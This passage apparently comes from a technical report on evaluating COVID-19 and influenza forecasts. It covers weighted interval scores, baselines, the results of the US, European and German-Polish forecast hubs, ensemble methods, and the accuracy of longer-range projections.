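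Overall coverage can also hide failures during surges, when forecasts matter most. If a model's 95% intervals contain the outcome in all of 40 quiet weeks but only 8 of 10 surge weeks, its overall coverage is still 96%. Coverage is also uncertain when there are few forecasts. A perfectly calibrated model's 95% intervals would cover 17 or fewer of 20 independent outcomes about 8% of the time. Checking coverage at several levels, such as 50%, 80% and 95%, is more informative than checking it at one.

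### Baselines and missing forecasts

A weighted interval score (WIS) of 50 may be good during a surge but poor in a quiet summer, so evaluators compare it with the score of a baseline forecast for the same weeks. The US hub's baseline uses the latest weekly count as its median for every future week and bases its intervals on past week-to-week changes.

This baseline is hard to beat when cases plateau but easy to beat when they grow steadily. In the example region, where cases double every week, its median forecast for next week is half the true figure. Cramer and colleagues also found that its largest errors tended to follow weeks when a state reported a batch of old deaths, so a model can gain an advantage just by correcting obvious reporting errors. A second baseline that continues the recent trend is worth adding, and Bracher and colleagues used one in the German-Polish study.

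Models are harder to compare when they don't all forecast the same weeks. In the invented example below, the baseline and model P forecast nine quiet weeks and one surge week, but model Q forecasts only the surge week.

| | Baseline | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIS in each quiet week | 10 | 10 | No forecast |
| WIS in the surge week | 60 | 30 | 33 |
| Average WIS | 15 | 12 | 33 |
| WIS divided by the baseline's for the same weeks | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
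| Relative WIS with pairwise adjustment | 1 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The plain average makes Q look worst, because it forecast only the hardest week. Dividing by the baseline's score for the same weeks makes Q look much better than P, because the baseline did badly in the surge. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, describe the pairwise method that forecast hubs use to reduce such distortions:

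1. For every pair of models, find the forecasts that both made and divide one model's average WIS by the other's.
2. For each model, take the geometric mean of its ratios. The last row of the table includes each model's ratio with itself, which is 1.
3. Divide each result by the baseline's, so that the baseline scores 1.

For Q, the ratios are 0.55 with the baseline, 1.1 with P and 1 with itself. Their geometric mean is 0.85, and dividing it by the baseline's geometric mean of 1.31 gives about 0.64. The adjustment narrows Q's lead over P but doesn't remove it, even though P beat Q in the only week that both forecast. With only a few models, it is safer to compare them on shared weeks alone.

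Teams might also skip weeks that look difficult. To discourage this, Bracher and colleagues gave each missing forecast in the German-Polish study the worst score any other team received for that target. Cramer and colleagues instead included only models with valid submissions in at least 60% of weeks.

### Raw counts or logarithms

Scores computed on raw counts grow with the counts, so large regions and peak weeks dominate the average. Suppose a model predicts 1,100 cases in a large region that reports 1,000, and 10 cases in a small region that reports 30. The first forecast is 10% too high and the second is a third of the reported count, but the raw errors are 100 and 20. After adding 1 to each count and taking natural logarithms, the errors are 0.10 and 1.04.

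In their paper on interval scores, Bracher and colleagues defend scoring forecasts on raw counts, arguing that predicting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than predicting 2 when 4 occur. Bosse and colleagues recommend scoring the logarithms of the counts as well, because this measures how well a model predicted growth. If the predicted average growth rate is wrong by 0.02 per day, the logarithmic error after 28 days is 0.02 × 28 = 0.56, regardless of the region's size.

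Raw scores also penalize overestimating growth more than underestimating it by the same amount. If the example region reports 700 cases a day after four weeks, a forecast whose growth rate is 0.02 per day too high predicts about 1,225, and one whose rate is too low by the same amount predicts about 400. The raw errors are 525 and 300, but the logarithmic errors are equal in size. Compared with logarithmic scores, raw scores therefore put more weight on overshooting a peak and less on missing the start of a wave.

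The constant added to counts before taking logarithms matters when the counts are small. Bosse and colleagues added 1 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. When they added only 0.001, the smallest countries in their European data received the most weight. The transformation also has to come before scoring, because taking the logarithm of the weighted interval score itself gives an improper score. In their simulation, overconfident models performed best under that improper score.

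For a single region, both versions of the WIS are useful. The logarithmic version shows whether the model tracks growth, and the raw version shows the size of the error in patients or cases. *When are predictions useful?* (Marshall, Parker and Gardner, 2024) proposes a score that includes a threshold for usefulness. The evaluator could also use this score if a decision depends on a particular margin, such as 20 spare beds.

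### Why not judge only the turning points?

Planners most want to know when a trend will change, but Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring forecasts only for the weeks when one did may favour models that regularly predict extreme changes, including when none occurs.

Suppose that cases either keep rising to 100 or turn and fall to 50, and that they turn in 5 of 50 weeks. A model that always predicts 50 has no error at the turning points, while one that always predicts 100 is wrong by 50 each time. But the first model also predicts 45 turns that don't happen, so its average error over all 50 weeks is 45, compared with 5 for the second.

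The problem comes from selecting weeks by their outcome. The evaluator can instead group forecasts by something known when the modeller made them, such as whether cases were rising. This shows how a model performs during growth without favouring models that predict false alarms. McDonald and colleagues grouped forecasts by whether cases rose or fell in the week being predicted, so their results for rising periods are open to this objection.

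### The format of forecast hubs

Forecasts from different teams are comparable only if they predict the same quantity. The US hub, which the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched in April 2020, asked for weekly counts by location and horizon, with weeks running from Sunday to Saturday. It named in advance the dataset it would use to score forecasts of deaths. Teams with several similar models had to choose their main entry beforehand, so they could not pick whichever scored best afterwards.

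A full probabilistic forecast consisted of 23 quantiles: 1%, 2.5%, every 5% from 5% to 95%, 97.5% and 99%. These give the median and 11 intervals, so K = 11 in the WIS formula. In earlier influenza contests, forecasters had to assign probabilities to fixed ranges of outcomes, but COVID-19 counts varied too much between places and months for one set of ranges to suit them all.

A forecast's label can overstate how far ahead it looks. In the German and Polish hub, teams used data up to Monday and could submit until Tuesday afternoon. The "one-week-ahead" forecast covered the week ending that Saturday, only five days after the last data. Comparing it with a forecast made seven full days ahead would favour the hub forecast.

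The US hub also asked for unconditional forecasts, which allow for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most teams submitted forecasts that depended on their own assumptions about those changes. Separate quantiles for each week are not enough to work out how high a peak might be, so a hub would have to collect whole simulated curves to estimate this.

### Testing on synthetic outbreaks

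Real epidemics provide few independent tests, because neighbouring regions often go through the same waves. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2025), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, propose testing models on many simulated epidemics instead. They simulated these with Covasim, the individual-based model used for the vaccine-trial projections described earlier.

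One simulation study changed four disease parameters, chosen from 13 to produce the most varied hospital curves. It set each parameter to its usual value, half that or double that, and ran each of the 81 combinations with four patterns of mobility: constant, seasonal, sudden lockdowns and real Swedish data. This gave 324 epidemics of 300 days each. Every 20 days, 14 models and six ensembles forecast the number of patients in hospital 7 and 14 days ahead.

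A statistical model that used past hospital numbers, infections and mobility had the best average rank of the 14 models by weighted interval score at both horizons. Compartmental models improved only slightly in rank at 14 days. The median of the models' forecasts tended to have a larger error when the forecasts were more spread out.

Simulated epidemics can test a model in situations its builders have never seen, and the true reproduction number is known. But Béchade and colleagues gave the models hospital data without delays or misreporting, along with daily figures for infections and mobility. When they supplied the infection and mobility figures less often, the leading statistical model became less accurate. They also fixed the mobility patterns in advance, so people in the simulations did not change their contacts as hospitals filled.

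The ensembles were also tested on real data, by forecasting Swedish hospital numbers in 2020. The best ensemble, which changes its weights with the reproduction number, scored 73.8, and a simple median of the models scored 77.4. One country in one year is too little data to establish such a small difference. Synthetic outbreaks are probably most useful for finding a model's weaknesses before an epidemic, but showing how well it works still requires stored forecasts of real counts.

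### A protocol for one regional model

1. Before the first forecast, publish the target, data source, horizons, scores and baselines, along with rules for missing forecasts and revised data.
2. Each week, save a dated copy of the data, the code, the policy assumptions and all 23 quantiles. Put the forecast somewhere public with a timestamp.
3. On the same day and from the same data, make two baseline forecasts, one that continues the latest count and one that continues the recent trend.
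4. Wait until late reports have arrived, then score every forecast against the same version of the outcome.
5. Calculate the average WIS for each horizon, on raw counts and on logarithms, and divide it by each baseline's average for the same weeks. Give a missing forecast the worse of the two baseline scores.
6. Report the coverage of the 50% and 95% intervals as counts, such as 17 out of 20, and split the WIS into width, overprediction and underprediction.
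7. Show the results separately for forecasts made while counts were rising, level and falling.
8. If the model changes, record the date and report the scores before and after it separately. Keep the failed forecasts in the record.

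## How forecasts one to four weeks ahead performed

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub holds the largest record of regional forecasts made before the outcomes were known. Most of its models beat the baseline for deaths, but few did for cases. Some compartmental models rank near the top and others near the bottom.

### US deaths

Cramer and colleagues compared 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths, one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The main scores cover the 50 states. The hub's own ensemble scored best. For most of that period, it took the median of all the teams' forecasts at each quantile. Its relative weighted interval score (WIS) was 0.61, meaning its penalty was 39% lower than the baseline's. Seventeen other models also beat the baseline, with scores below 1.

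The table shows the ensemble, the baseline and a selection of different types of model. Bracher and colleagues describe four of these models (USC, LANL, DELPHI and UCLA) because the same teams also submitted forecasts for Germany and Poland.

| Model (Cramer and colleagues) | Type | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | Median of all teams | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
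| UMass-MechBayes | Compartmental, Bayesian | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | Neural network | 0.75 | 41% | 84% |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | Compartmental, reduced to linear regressions | 0.75 | 22% | 52% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Statistical time series | 0.78 | 42% | 77% |
| IHME-SEIR | Compartmental | 0.79 | 25% | 59% |
| LANL-GrowthRate | Growth rate | 0.85 | 38% | 83% |
| CovidAnalytics-DELPHI | Compartmental | 0.99 | 46% | 82% |
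| Baseline | Repeats the latest count | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | Compartmental | 1.37 | 9% | 31% |

Values for the compartmental models range from 0.63 to 1.37, so knowing that a model is compartmental gives a planner very little information about how well it will forecast deaths.

Part of the difference comes from the intervals. The USC model's central forecasts had 28% less error than the baseline's, close to the ensemble's 34%, but its 95% intervals missed almost half of the outcomes. Covid19Sim-Simulator's central forecasts had 15% less error than the baseline's, but it scored slightly worse overall, with a relative WIS of 1.02, because its 95% intervals contained only 34% of outcomes. Wider intervals would probably have put it ahead of the baseline, but they would not have done the same for UCLA-SuEIR, whose central forecasts had 21% more error than the baseline's.

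Extra data did not guarantee a good score either. Three of the seven best individual models used only counts of cases, hospital patients and deaths, while the other four also used data such as mobility or demographics.

All the models became less accurate at longer horizons, but the baseline worsened faster than most. Its average WIS rose from 35.8 one week ahead to 70.1 four weeks ahead, and the number of models that beat it rose from 11 to 19. The baseline forecasts that deaths will stay level, which is harder to improve on one week ahead than four, because much of the error at one week is noise in reporting.

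Forecast performance during surges differed from the average over the 79 weeks. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. The ensemble's four-week-ahead forecasts were at their worst in the first week of December 2020, when 15 of the 26 other models did better.

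The ensemble performed consistently well. It was the only model to rank in the top half of models for more than 75% of the outcomes it forecast, although it produced the single best forecast less often than any other model. It was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location, with a relative WIS ranging from 0.4 in New York, New Jersey and Indiana to 0.9 in Vermont, Guam and the US Virgin Islands.

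Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) reached a much less favourable result for the same hub in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*. They scored four-week-ahead death forecasts for 2021 and found that most models did worse than the baseline. The teams had made these forecasts in real time, and only the score was chosen later.

That choice probably explains much of the disagreement. Colonna and colleagues multiplied a measure of the forecasts' narrowness by the p-value from a calibration test, which checks whether outcomes fall between a model's quantiles as often as they should. The p-value can vary by several orders of magnitude, but the narrowness measure varies only by a factor of about three, so calibration largely determines the score. The baseline's forecasts are wide and well calibrated, so it does better on this score than on the WIS. Colonna and colleagues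 also compared all the models on the same 1,572 outcomes. This is fairer to models that skipped different weeks, but it left out 18 weeks of the year entirely.

The central forecasts had a median bias of 14% across models, usually towards too few deaths. For a model in the middle of the ranking, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths had a geometric standard deviation of about 1.9. If the errors are roughly log-normal, about one in three actual death counts was more than 1.9 times the bias-corrected forecast or less than about 53% of it.

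### US cases

Case forecasts did much worse. Lopez and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million of them from late July 2020 to December 2021, about 9.4 million of which were for individual counties. Seven of 22 teams beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 did for the country as a whole. Lopez and colleagues write in their abstract that most case forecasts outperformed a naive baseline, but they write in their discussion that few teams did, and these results do not support the claim in the abstract.

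Six models beat the baseline at both levels, including the hub ensemble, the USC compartmental model, Los Alamos's growth-rate model and Microsoft's DeepSTIA. LNQ-ens1, a mixture of three machine-learning models whose builders reset the weights by hand each week, was the best by most measures. It was the only one whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes for the nation, states and counties alike. But its forecasts stopped in June 2021 and did not cover the Delta or Omicron waves, so its record comes from a shorter and probably easier period.

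Most intervals were far too narrow. Some teams' 95% intervals contained as few as 23% of outcomes, and no team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% at any geographic level. The intervals failed mostly when cases were changing quickly. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of outcomes. In November 2020, even the ensemble's 95% intervals for the following week did so.

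The baseline, which always predicts no change, beat most teams even when cases were rising or falling, because its intervals were wide enough to include more of the outcomes. Teams also tended to recognise growth too late, predicting increases most often for weeks when cases were peaking.

For most teams, relative WIS was worse in smaller areas, although the hub ensemble's was nearly the same at every geographic level. Lopez and colleagues attribute the worse scores to chance, which matters more when counts are small. At the example region's rate of 44 cases a day per million people, a county of 10,000 would report about three cases a week, with Poisson noise of 57%, compared with 6% for the whole region. But the same noise affects the baseline, so noise alone should pull every model's relative WIS towards 1. Scores above 1, such as those of the Los Alamos model in smaller counties, suggest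 that the forecast intervals allowed for too little noise.

The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021, after repeated periods of low interval coverage during surges. The last set, posted at the start of the Omicron wave, was the worst. In most locations, reported cases fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval at every horizon.

Lopez and colleagues repeated their comparison of epidemic phases without the weeks whose counts health departments later revised, and again without outlying counts. Their conclusions hardly changed, so these problems with the data do not explain the results.

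### Why deaths were easier to forecast

Deaths come later than case reports, so a forecast of deaths depends more on infections that have already happened than a forecast of cases does. The table uses the average delays given earlier in the report, which are nine days from infection to a published case and 16 days from infection to death.

| Forecast horizon | Infections behind the forecast cases | Infections behind the forecast deaths |
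|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2 days ago | 9 days ago |
| 2 weeks | 5 days from now | 2 days ago |
| 4 weeks | 19 days from now | 12 days from now |

Most of next week's deaths come from infections already reflected in today's case count, so a modeller can predict them largely by multiplying recent cases by the usual share of patients who die. Of the 28 death models in Cramer and colleagues' study, 24 used case data. Ordinary surveillance provides no similar early signal for cases. Delays in registering deaths increase this difference, because the deaths being forecast then come from even earlier infections.

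The delay to death also varies widely between patients, which smooths the curve of deaths. If the delays were spread evenly over their central 95% range, from 3.6 to 42.9 days, doubling infections for one week would raise deaths by at most 18%, while reported cases would nearly double.

Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, report that death counts contained fewer errors and needed fewer corrections than case counts. They also note that one infection typically leads to the next in less than a week. A case forecast for more than two weeks ahead is therefore valid only if both transmission and testing stay stable over several rounds of infection.

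The link between cases and deaths can change too. In Germany in late 2020, total cases levelled off but cases among the oldest people kept rising. Most models did not account for age, and they underestimated deaths for several weeks in late November and December.

The delay that makes deaths easier to forecast also makes them a late warning.

### The European hub

The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts for 32 countries between March 2021 and March 2022. Sherratt and colleagues calculated a relative WIS for each combination of model, country, horizon and type of count. The median was 1.04 for individual models, slightly worse than the baseline, and 0.71 for the hub's ensemble.

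| Ensemble's median relative WIS (Sherratt and colleagues) | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Deaths | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Relative to the baseline, the ensemble did at least as well for cases as for deaths one week ahead, and did better for deaths only at longer horizons. This is what we would expect given the delays from infection to a reported case or death, because one-week forecasts of both concern infections that have already happened.

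The ensemble's intervals were also more reliable for deaths than for cases. The case intervals contained about the right share of outcomes one week ahead but increasingly too few after that. The 95% intervals for deaths were well calibrated at all four horizons. Sherratt and colleagues concluded that users should put more weight on death forecasts than on case forecasts beyond two weeks.

These scores somewhat overstate how accurate the forecasts were for people using them in real time. Sherratt and colleagues excluded forecasts made around any count that was later revised by more than 5%, and users could not know in advance which weeks those would be.

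### Germany and Poland in autumn 2020

The preregistered study by Bracher and colleagues covers only ten weeks, from 12 October to 19 December 2020. This period was hard to forecast, with a second wave, new restrictions and changes in testing in both countries. The table gives the average WIS for weekly cases.

| Model (Bracher and colleagues) | Type | Germany, 1 week | Germany, 2 weeks | Poland, 1 week | Poland, 2 weeks |
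|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epi1Ger | Compartmental | 5,709 | 21,058 | No forecast | No forecast |
| DELPHI | Compartmental | 29,004 | 61,447 | 23,266 | 45,815 |
| EpiNow2 | Growth rate | 7,932 | 27,293 | 7,041 | 25,308 |
| MOCOS-agent1 | Agent-based | No forecast | No forecast | 9,124 | 24,976 |
| EpiExpert | Human judgement | 8,781 | 22,157 | 9,574 | 24,980 |
| Median ensemble | Combination | 8,094 | 25,017 | 8,862 | 24,620 |
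| Baseline | Repeats the latest count | 12,998 | 25,543 | 18,119 | 35,107 |

One compartmental model had the best score in the table for German cases and another had the worst. The comparison is a little unfair to DELPHI, which received the worst score of any team for each week it missed. But even when DELPHI did forecast, only four of its eight one-week-ahead 95% intervals for German cases contained the outcome.

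Bracher and colleagues sorted the models into five types and found no clear sign that any type did better overall. Growth-rate models were more prone to overshoot after a change in trend. EpiExpert, which averaged the predictions that experts and other volunteers entered on a website, did well at those moments, perhaps because people can take a newly announced restriction into account before it affects the counts.

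Forecasting was hardest in early November, when German cases flattened after a partial lockdown and a change in testing rules. Nearly all the models had predicted faster growth. Epi1Ger and EpiNow2 adjusted quickly even though neither modelled the restrictions, so explicit policy information was not essential for detecting the change soon after it happened.

Beyond one or two weeks, almost no model meaningfully beat the baseline for cases, but several did for deaths, up to three or four weeks ahead. The shape of the curves partly explains this difference. The baseline predicts no change, which suited German cases because they were level for about half the period, but not German deaths, which rose steadily.

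The median ensemble performed well but not outstandingly. Its average WIS for Polish deaths one week ahead was 148, compared with 147 for MOCOS-agent1 and 275 for the baseline. Some models were also at a disadvantage because their builders had designed them to study the effects of restrictions over months rather than to follow the latest counts closely.

### What combining models achieves

An ensemble improves on its typical member when some members predict too high and others too low. Suppose that 100 deaths occur and three models predict 70, 90 and 140. Their median is wrong by 10, while the models are wrong by 27 on average. If they predict 60, 70 and 80 instead, the median is wrong by 30, which is also the models' average error. Surges look more like the second case, because most models underestimate them.

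The method of combining forecasts matters most when one model is badly wrong. If three models give upper limits of 120, 150 and 900, the median is 150 but the mean is 390. The European hub used the mean until July 2021, when its organisers switched to the median because highly anomalous forecasts had produced extremely wide intervals. Sherratt and colleagues later tested both methods retrospectively, using the original forecasts for the whole year.

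| Ratio of the ensemble's score to the baseline's (Sherratt and colleagues) | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, mean | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Cases, median | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Deaths, mean | 1.81 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 0.84 |
| Deaths, median | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

For deaths, the mean ensemble was worse than the baseline at three of the four horizons, while the median ensemble comfortably beat the baseline at all four. A minor drawback of the median ensemble is that its distribution can have an odd shape when there are few models. In one forecast of Polish cases, for example, the 25% quantile and the median were almost identical.

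The hubs gained little from giving more weight to models with good past scores. In Europe, weighting lowered the mean ensemble's one-week ratio for deaths from 1.81 to 0.65 but did not improve the median ensemble. In Germany and Poland it brought no systematic benefit, and for US cases the weighted ensemble did not beat the simple median. Past performance is a weak guide because a model's relative accuracy changes between phases of an epidemic and teams keep changing their models.

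Funk (2026) uses the European hub's forecasts to test how an ensemble's size and make-up affect its performance. Including more models made ensembles more accurate and more stable, but selecting the better ones gave no particular advantage. Diversity among the models also had no clear effect, which is surprising because errors should cancel more often between models that work differently. However, models of different types may still miss the same turning points. Funk concludes that organisers would gain more from raising participation to a moderate level than from optimising the models they include.

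A regional health department that can find a few other teams willing to forecast its counts will probably gain more from taking the median of their forecasts than from perfecting its own model. But combining forecasts does not guarantee accuracy. The worst relative WIS among the 28 US death models, 3.17, belonged to an ensemble, epiforecasts-ensemble1. Its 95% intervals contained 87% of outcomes, so a small number of extreme forecasts may have caused most of its poor score.

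### Mechanistic against statistical models

Compartmental models are mechanistic, meaning they describe how infections cause further infections, while statistical time-series models only extend patterns in past counts. If knowledge of transmission helps short-term forecasting, mechanistic models should be more accurate than statistical ones in a fair comparison.

In *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023) retrospectively forecast cases in six large US states one and two weeks ahead. They did this for every week from March 2020 to March 2021, fitting each model to the previous two months of data. The two mechanistic models, EpiEstim and EpiNow2, use a renewal equation, which calculates new infections from the reproduction number and from past infections weighted by how infectious those people are now. The equation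 is mathematically equivalent to an SEIR model under certain assumptions about timing, though it is not itself a compartmental model.

The three statistical models were SARIMA, a seasonal autoregressive model that predicts each count from earlier counts and forecast errors; Prophet, a general forecasting program that fits trends with occasional changes of slope; and a Gaussian process, which assumes that counts close together in time tend to be similar. Banholzer and colleagues scored the forecasts on a logarithmic scale with a measure closely related to the WIS.

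The Gaussian process had the best overall score and Prophet the worst. SARIMA and the two mechanistic models had similar scores in between. At two weeks, the Gaussian process's lead over SARIMA and EpiEstim was not statistically significant. As a group, the statistical models were thus at least as accurate as the mechanistic models, but the gap between the best and worst statistical models was larger than the gap between the two groups.

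Banholzer and colleagues also tested how well each model predicted hotspots, defined as a rise of more than 25% in weekly cases. The table shows the chance, in percent, that a model gave a higher hotspot probability to a week that became a hotspot than to one that did not. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Model (Banholzer and colleagues) | Type | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
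| EpiEstim | Mechanistic | 76 | 68 |
| EpiNow2 | Mechanistic | 73 | 66 |
| SARIMA | Statistical | 77 | 70 |
| Gaussian process | Statistical | 79 | 74 |
| Prophet | Statistical | 82 | 78 |

Prophet gave the best early warning of growth despite having the worst overall score, so a planner who mainly wants that warning might choose a different model from one who wants accurate counts.

The test differed from real forecasting in two ways. It used case data as revised by January 2022, which no forecaster had at the time, and it reported the version of each model that scored best over the test year, although Banholzer and colleagues found that the choice of version made only a marginal difference. The test also included no compartmental model with its own hospital data, age groups or policy assumptions, so it does not show how such a model would have compared.

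The record for influenza forecasts is longer. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* compares model types over ten years of CDC's annual influenza forecasting challenge. In the earlier seasons, when teams forecast doctor visits for influenza-like illness, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones. In the more recent seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions, the types did not differ consistently. Ensembles did better overall.

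Bracher and colleagues cite similar findings from earlier studies of influenza and dengue, where statistical models had a slight advantage. They suggest that mechanistic models might do better for a new disease, because statistical models would have no past seasons to learn from. The COVID-19 results do not settle this, because the hubs began after the first wave had started, and by autumn 2020 statistical models already had several months of counts to work with.

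### Why hub data cannot isolate the effect of model type

Comparing the average score of a hub's compartmental models with that of its other models would not show what compartmental equations contribute, because the models differ in too many other ways.

UCLA-SuEIR's poor score could come from the team's choice of equations, data, noise model, method of calculating intervals or manual corrections. Its 95% intervals contained only 31% of outcomes, but the SEIR equations don't require such narrow intervals. The 95% intervals of UMass-MechBayes, another compartmental model, contained 93%.

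The labels are also ambiguous. Bracher and colleagues class the USC model as compartmental, although it reduces the epidemic to a set of linear regressions. They class Los Alamos's model as a growth-rate model, although it tracks susceptible and infectious people. Swapping the two models' categories would be defensible and would change the averages.

Teams also joined and left during the pandemic and revised their models, often without documenting the changes in detail. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether LNQ-ens1 did well because of one of its component models, its data or its hand-set weights. Sherratt and colleagues had only short descriptions of teams' methods and no record of whether those methods later changed. Cramer and colleagues note that the US hub never collected versions of a model with one feature removed. They add that no study of its existing forecasts could separate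 the effect of a feature from everything else about how a team built and checked its model.

Even if every model were described perfectly, there would be little independent evidence for comparing types of model, because thousands of overlapping forecasts may cover only a few epidemic waves. There are also perhaps half a dozen models of each type, so one very good or very bad team can decide the result.

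An ablation study would give a clearer answer. Each week, one team would forecast the same counts with two models that use the same data and noise model and differ only in how they describe transmission. In the example region, a modeller could run the SEIR model alongside a version that continues the recent growth rate, with the same reporting delays and negative binomial noise. If the two did equally well over several waves, the compartments would not be improving the short-term forecast, though the modeller might still need them to estimate the effect of a policy.

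### The seasons since the pandemic

Forecast hubs have continued for ordinary respiratory seasons, with results similar to those for COVID-19. Schienle (2026) describes real-time forecasts from eight models for Germany in the 2024–25 season. The main targets were visits to family doctors for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones, whichever virus caused them. Because the health agencies later revised all these counts, the forecasts included a nowcasting step. This step worked well overall, but the Christmas break made some models' estimates too high in early January.

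The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and most models beat simple benchmarks. They again did poorly around the peak, where many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early, for example in late January instead of mid-February for severe infections. During the pandemic, many models had predicted too many cases when German cases levelled off in November 2020, while most US teams had predicted too few at peaks. The ensemble was among the best forecasters but did not consistently beat the individual models.

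In the newest large evaluation, CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), 34 teams forecast US influenza hospital admissions from November 2025 to May 2026, and 39 models had enough forecasts to be compared. CDC's ensemble ranked seventh and was one of the 12 models that consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction.

The ensemble still failed when the trend changed. Its 50% and 95% intervals both missed the increase in admissions in late December 2025 and the decrease in mid-January. Admissions peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December.

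Google's science AI model ranked first, as Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* on the day CDC published its evaluation. The model made its forecasts in real time, which makes the result stronger evidence than a retrospective benchmark. CDC (2026) had included an entry named Google_SAI-FluEns, presumably the same model, in the forecasts it published in February 2026.

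First place in one season is still limited evidence that a model will keep outperforming the others, because several models in a field of 39 may be about equally good, and chance then helps decide which one wins. The ranking is also weak evidence on whether AI methods beat compartmental ones in general, for the same reasons that apply to the COVID-19 hubs.

A regional planner cannot assume that a model that forecasts influenza well would do equally well with a new virus. Influenza returns nearly every winter, and CDC has run its influenza forecasting challenge since 2013, so modelers can learn from many earlier epidemics how quickly admissions tend to rise and fall. In the spring of 2020, they had no earlier COVID-19 season to learn from.

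## How projections months ahead performed

Hospitals hire staff and governments order vaccines months in advance, so planners often need to look further ahead than the four weeks that most hub forecasts covered. There is less evidence on longer predictions because few teams made them regularly and kept the old versions. In the available records, errors were several times larger for predictions three to five months ahead than for those one week ahead, and models often missed later increases.

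### Deaths up to 12 weeks ahead

*Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 386 models and evaluated the seven that forecast deaths in at least five countries and had a public archive of dated forecasts. For forecasts released in October 2020, the median error in total deaths rose from 1.0% after one week to 26.9% after 12 weeks. At 12 weeks the USC model had the smallest error, 23.7%, and DELPHI the largest, 36.4%.

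The researchers were from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, and IHME's model came second with 24.6%. They published their data and code, so others can check the result, but they also chose the measure used to compare the models.

That measure makes the forecasts look better than they were. It compares total deaths since the start of the pandemic, and Friedman and colleagues shifted every forecast to match the recorded total on its release date. Earlier deaths therefore increase the total without increasing the error. Suppose a model predicts 60 more deaths in the example region over 12 weeks, and 200 occur. The table shows the error if 344 or 2,000 people had died before the forecast.

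| | 344 earlier deaths | 2,000 earlier deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted total | 404 | 2,060 |
| Actual total | 544 | 2,200 |
| Error in total deaths | 26% | 6% |
| Error in new deaths | 70% | 70% |
| Error in total deaths if the model had predicted no more deaths at all | 37% | 9% |

The same bad forecast has an error of 26% early in an epidemic and 6% later. Percentage errors in total deaths therefore tend to shrink as an epidemic gets older, even if the forecasts don't improve. The last row shows why such a score needs to be compared with a baseline, but none of the seven models was a baseline. An error of 26.9% could reflect real skill or very little, depending on how many people died during the 12 weeks.

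A median also doesn't show how large the worst errors were. Six weeks ahead, the median error was 11.4% in high-income countries but 29.8% in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, where deaths rose steeply that winter. Many models did not include seasonal effects and predicted flat or falling deaths for the northern winter.

Friedman and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the date when daily deaths would peak. The median error was 8 days for forecasts made one week before the peak, 20 days at six weeks and 29 days at eight weeks. If a forecast made in early January put the peak on 1 March, the actual peak would fall between 31 January and 30 March only about half the time. The test was fairly easy, because it used only forecasts made after deaths had begun to rise towards a peak that did occur. It does not show whether the models could predict a wave before it started.

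Predicted peak dates are unstable, mainly because early data barely determine R, as explained earlier. In *Long-term forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic*, Martinez, Aragon and Nunes (2020) also found that the predicted peak and final number of cases in two Brazilian states depended heavily on how many days of data they fitted.

### Up to 20 weeks ahead in the US hub

Two teams in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub regularly forecast deaths 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states. Cramer and colleagues found that the teams' average WIS was 2.9 to 4 times as high at 20 weeks as at one week. Wider prediction intervals account for part of the increase, but most of it came from predicting too few deaths. The forecasts did not allow enough for the possibility of another wave.

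The accuracy of projections did not differ clearly between 8 and 20 weeks ahead. One possible reason is that the current state of an epidemic is of little use for predicting deaths more than two months ahead, so another three months make little difference. The comparison included only two teams, which is too few to settle this.

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, used far more of the hub's data to find which kinds of model forecast best at long range. They collected 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths that 61 models produced between April 2020 and March 2021, looking 1 to 20 weeks ahead. They scored only the central forecasts and compared each type of model with a constant forecast, which repeats the latest count. On average, accuracy worsened by 8% for each extra week ahead.

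They also recorded whether each compartmental model reset its state before forecasting. A model that runs from the start of an epidemic can drift away from the data. If it has 500 infectious people today when recent counts imply 1,000, its forecast starts at half the right level. Resetting corrects the number of people in each compartment before the forecast begins. Kalman and particle filters do this as new data arrive, and a modeller can do it by hand on the forecast date.

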